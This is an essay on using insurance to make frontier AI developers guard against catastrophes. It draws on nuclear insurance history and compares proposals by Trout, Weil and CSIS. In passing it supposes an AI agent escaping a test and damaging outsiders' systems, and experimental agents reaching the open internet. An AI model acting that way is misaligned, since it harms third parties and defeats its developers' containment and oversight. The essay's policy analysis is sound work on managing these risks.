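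One reason developers may spend too little on preventing disasters is that they compete for customers and investors. Reducing hallucinations improves a developer's product, but spending the same money to prevent a disaster that would probably never have happened may only put it behind its competitors. Trout cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" priority when the examples of safety research included biased AI. Trout infers that work on catastrophic risks is especially neglected, though a change in a survey question is weak evidence for this.

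Safety research also helps competitors. If one developer pays for a better way to detect deception, others can copy it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. An insurer that covers several developers would gain from a discovery that makes all of them safer. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI makes the same point about fire insurance, where a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours and a company that insures the whole street benefits more from it than the homeowner does.

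Developers' optimism adds to the danger. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous type of model is safe to release. If they decide independently, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it. The public's safety then depends on the most optimistic developer. Trout thinks insurers would be more cautious, partly because European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200.

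### Why the owner of the insurer matters

A disaster at one developer could also damage the others, as customers lost trust and governments imposed new restrictions. Trout considers this a major reason to expect developers to take too little care. It is also the main reason to prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders.

Suppose a stronger system for containing experimental models costs a developer $300 million a year and reduces the developer's yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The disaster would cost that developer $20 billion in damages and each of its four rivals $10 billion in lost business. It would also cause $100 billion in uncompensated harm.

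| Whose losses count | Yearly benefit of the system | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's, without insurance | $200 million | No |
| An ordinary insurer's, if it covers all the damages | $200 million | No |
| All five developers' | $600 million | Yes |
| Everyone's | $1.6 billion | Yes |

An ordinary insurer has no reason to require the system, because it does not pay for the rivals' lost business. A mutual owned by all five developers would have a reason, since its owners would suffer those losses. But if the system cost $1 billion, the mutual would reject it too, even though the public would be better off with it, because much of the harm the system would prevent falls on people other than the mutual's owners.

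### Would the insurer make the effort?

Insurers of frontier developers have several reasons to underwrite carefully. They have only a few such clients, each large enough to justify a permanent team of engineers. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer that could lose billions in one event also needs to understand the risk before it sells cover, because it can't rely on learning from claims.

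Studies of pollution insurance offer some support. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful or improved their behaviour only slightly, while cover for severe accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. These studies involve different countries and industries, which may explain part of the contrast.

Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 2001, commercial policies typically included terrorism at no extra charge. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, but property insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily on cover for interrupted business. Trout concludes that insurers can handle a known danger of uncertain size reasonably well. A law that named the AI catastrophes insurers must cover would at least force them to study those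 risks.

Deliberate misuse is harder for insurers to deal with because criminals adapt to each safeguard. Harms that appear many years later are also harder. Insurers were still paying for asbestos exposures from the 1950s and 1960s decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed.

Liability law also affects the insurer's incentives. If a developer pays only when it has been careless, courts will often judge it by what other developers do. A monopoly insurer could then save money by keeping the industry's standards low, and might even oppose a costly new safeguard that would make its other clients look negligent. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

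According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that means liability without proof of carelessness, a developer whose agent escaped a test and damaged a stranger's systems could not defend itself by showing that its precautions were normal for the industry. The draft might not cover a criminal's deliberate use of a model in an attack, because the harmful action might not count as unintended. These details would matter a lot to insurers pricing the risk.

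### What happened in nuclear power

American nuclear insurance is the closest precedent for most of these proposals. In the 1950s, electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers had no record of reactor accidents to study. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required this insurance and clarified who would owe damages. Insurers pooled their money to provide $60 million per plant, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

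Congress changed the arrangement in 1975 so that operators would gradually replace the government's layer by insuring one another. Today, these are the layers of coverage for harm to the public.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, from premiums that operators pay in advance | $500 million per site |
| Second | All reactor operators, after an accident at any plant | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or some $15 billion in all |
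| Anything above that | Congress would decide | No fixed amount |

For example, if an accident caused $5 billion of damage, the insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would share the other $4.5 billion. With 95 reactors, that is about $47 million per reactor, even for those on the other side of the country. The second layer is much larger than the first, but operators pay nothing towards it until one of them has an accident.

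American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is a joint underwriting association, a pool through which many insurers share a risk that few would take alone. It has a monopoly on the first layer of coverage. Its nuclear engineers inspect the plants, and ANI charges more to insure the ones they rate as riskier. These ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. ANI therefore seems to set each plant's price according to its safety, which cyber insurers mostly failed to do for their clients.

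Nuclear insurers also did well at estimating the overall risk. A 1981 study worked out from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the report's would mean one every 200 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But the 1981 study came after the Three Mile Island accident, so some of the insurers' caution may have been hindsight.

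The Three Mile Island accident is the best evidence against relying on insurance to prevent accidents. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Pennsylvania plant, which American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) already insured for harm to the public. Nuclear insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but insurance had not prevented the accident. Nobody knows how many other accidents ANI's inspections may have prevented.

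After the accident, operators realised that a failure at one plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also founded a mutual insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers operators' own losses, such as damage to a plant. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, so one that ignored INPO could lose its insurance as well as the respect of its peers. INPO's inspections also affect what NEIL charges.

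Trout thinks the American nuclear industry became unusually good at policing itself, and takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers owned by outside investors. But NEIL and ANI differ in more than ownership. NEIL covers different losses, and it began work when regulators were tightening the rules and the public was frightened. INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. INPO once forced out two senior executives at a plant's owner by passing damaging information to the commission.

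Nuclear operators had been liable for each other's accidents since 1975, but they created INPO and their mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island. Shared liability alone was not enough to bring them together. Trout suspects that the timing of payments also mattered, because operators notice a premium every year but can easily ignore a bill that comes only after a disaster.

### Three proposals for AI

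Trout, Weil and the think tank CSIS all borrow from the nuclear system, but for different purposes.

| | Trout | Weil | CSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make developers take more care over catastrophes | Replace safety auditors whom developers choose and pay | Keep cover available so that businesses can adopt AI |
| Losses covered | A few named catastrophes | Harm that private insurers can afford to pay for | Linked, catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers can absorb |
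| Main insurer | A mutual, or failing that a compulsory pool | Insurers that meet ordinary solvency and conduct rules | The federal government, above private insurers |
| Losses above the limit | Possibly government cover at a price based on risk | Public oversight, shared liability and possibly government cover | A backstop in layers, which Congress would prepare in stages |

Trout would require only a few frontier developers to carry insurance, with limits of about $2 billion or more. The policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Insurers would need a strong financial rating. Pure captives, which insure only their parent company, would not meet the requirement, because a developer that insured itself this way would be no more careful than before.

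Trout contrasts this with requiring many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of general AI cover. Insurers would compete to sell it, exclude catastrophes where they could, and spend little time on each client. The richest developers would use their own captive insurers. Such a law would probably add very little safety.

Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell the coverage Trout proposes. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer limits of some hundreds of millions of dollars, but no coverage to be available much above $500 million. Trout therefore proposes that government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force insurers into a pool like ANI if the developers do not. A mutual should be cheaper because it returns any surplus to its members, and it could borrow their engineers, as the nuclear industry's bodies do.

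A $2 billion policy is small for a company that can raise $81 billion, and Trout doubts that even $20 billion in cash would change how some chief executives behave. The mutual would therefore influence developers less through the money at stake than through the law, because a developer it refused to insure could not legally continue. In practice the mutual would be issuing licences, so its voting rules and its independence from its members would matter at least as much as its premiums.

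Under Weil's proposal, insurers would charge a developer more if it was hard to evaluate, and the developer could lower its premium by giving them better evidence. Insurers would also reassess a developer that released the weights of a model it had previously kept on its own servers, because the developer could no longer control how people used the model.

Trout notes that Weil would prefer the insurance to start paying only once a developer had used up its own assets. This limits moral hazard by keeping the developer exposed to losses from its own mistakes, but it also gives the insurer less reason to inspect. If a developer could pay the first $100 billion itself, its insurer would lose nothing in an accident that cost $50 billion. The design therefore suits a start-up with few assets much better than it suits Anthropic.

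Weil suggests that every frontier developer should owe a share of any harm beyond what insurers can pay, as nuclear reactor operators do. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a developer's carelessness caused $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion instead. The expected harm was about $1 billion, and a court could charge the developer that much while it was still able to pay. This would make developers take account of disasters that would bankrupt them. However, courts would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, and developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses.

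The CSIS backstop is meant to address accumulation risk, which CSIS worries could drive insurers out of the market, and has less to do with the developers' own behaviour. If government agreed to pay the most extreme losses, insurers could keep selling cover to businesses such as the hotel vendor. Trout and colleagues also expect that covering the worst losses will require government help, a developers' mutual and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly withdrew, as they did from terrorism cover after 2001.

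### Can anyone price this?

Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing ordinary AI risks apply even more strongly to catastrophic ones. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage. That may be enough to sell a policy, but it does not ensure that safer developers pay less.

Trout's contacts thought insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. If the yearly chance of losing the full amount were 0.5 percent, expected claims would be $1.5 million, and most of the premium would pay for uncertainty and for the capital behind the policy. A developer that halved its risk would save the insurer $750,000 a year on average, which is trivial to both of them. The developer could save much more on its premium by letting the insurer examine its systems, if that reduced the charge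 for uncertainty. Catastrophe premiums are therefore more likely to give developers a reason to be open with insurers than a reason to be safer.

Trout argues that an insurer can still set conditions without a precise price. For instance, it could refuse to cover a developer that let experimental agents reach the open internet. Trout adds that a government agency would be just as ignorant, since most of the people who understand these systems work for the developers. A mutual could draw on their knowledge, but it would have to borrow staff from the companies it judges.

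### Bailouts and backstops

A developer may take less care if it expects the government to rescue it. Trout calls this charity hazard and thinks it is growing, because politicians of both American parties increasingly treat AI companies as vital to the economy and national security. Besides bailing out a bankrupt developer, the government could help by paying victims, cleaning up the damage or giving the developer favourable contracts. But an AI disaster might bring harsh new rules instead. Trout found that the government gave little help to the companies responsible for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, though they relied on its emergency services at first.

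A formal backstop would make the rescue predictable, and government could charge for it. Suppose government covered AI losses between $20 billion and $120 billion, and had a 0.1 percent chance each year of paying the full $100 billion. The average cost would be $100 million a year, and developers could pay at least that much in premiums. Charging careful developers less would give developers some reason to improve. A free backstop would give the largest subsidy to the most dangerous companies.

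A flat levy would raise the money without rewarding developers for being careful. The United States funds part of its response to oil spills with a tax on each barrel, and a careful company pays the same per barrel as a careless one. Trout thinks such funds create the worst moral hazard and make sense only alongside strict regulation. Terrorism insurance offers another model, in which government and private insurers share extreme losses up to $100 billion a year. Weil points out that Congress could choose a different cap for AI.

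### A club of competitors

A developers' mutual would bring rivals together to set rules for each other. That could help them agree not to cut corners, though such an agreement would probably need some protection from competition law. The largest developers might also design requirements that a new competitor could not afford, or settle on a low standard that suited them all. Trout suggests scaling the required cover to a company's activity, which would help small developers with the cost but would not give them more votes.

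After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the lawsuit began to reveal embarrassing facts about both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the revelations stopped. The industry's shared reputation had given it a reason to improve safety, but also a reason to keep the public from learning what had gone wrong. An AI mutual would have the same incentive for secrecy after every serious incident. A law creating one could require it to publish its inspection standards and report serious failures to government.

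Insurers might also lobby to limit the damages that developers owe. Trout cites a study that found little sign that the insurance lobby influenced American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that lawyers for injured people lobby too. Both points are reassuring about ordinary insurers, but less so about a mutual whose owners would include some of the world's richest companies.

### Public regulators

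Private oversight could also give government less reason to build its own expertise. Legislators might cite the mutual's inspections as a reason not to create a public regulator, and the few people able to do such inspections might join the mutual instead of the government. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025), the European Parliament adviser Kai Zenner accepts that insurers can improve AI safety, but warns that letting them lead could hurt small European companies, which may be unable to afford the cover.

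Trout takes the concern seriously but argues that the two kinds of oversight can support each other. Insurers sometimes develop a safety measure that government later makes compulsory, as happened with car airbags, and companies police themselves better when they fear stricter laws. Both points assume that the government can act. INPO could push out a plant's executives because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the power to close the plant. An AI mutual that wanted to stop a member from training a dangerous model would need the support of a regulator with similar powers, and the federal bills that would create one have not become law.
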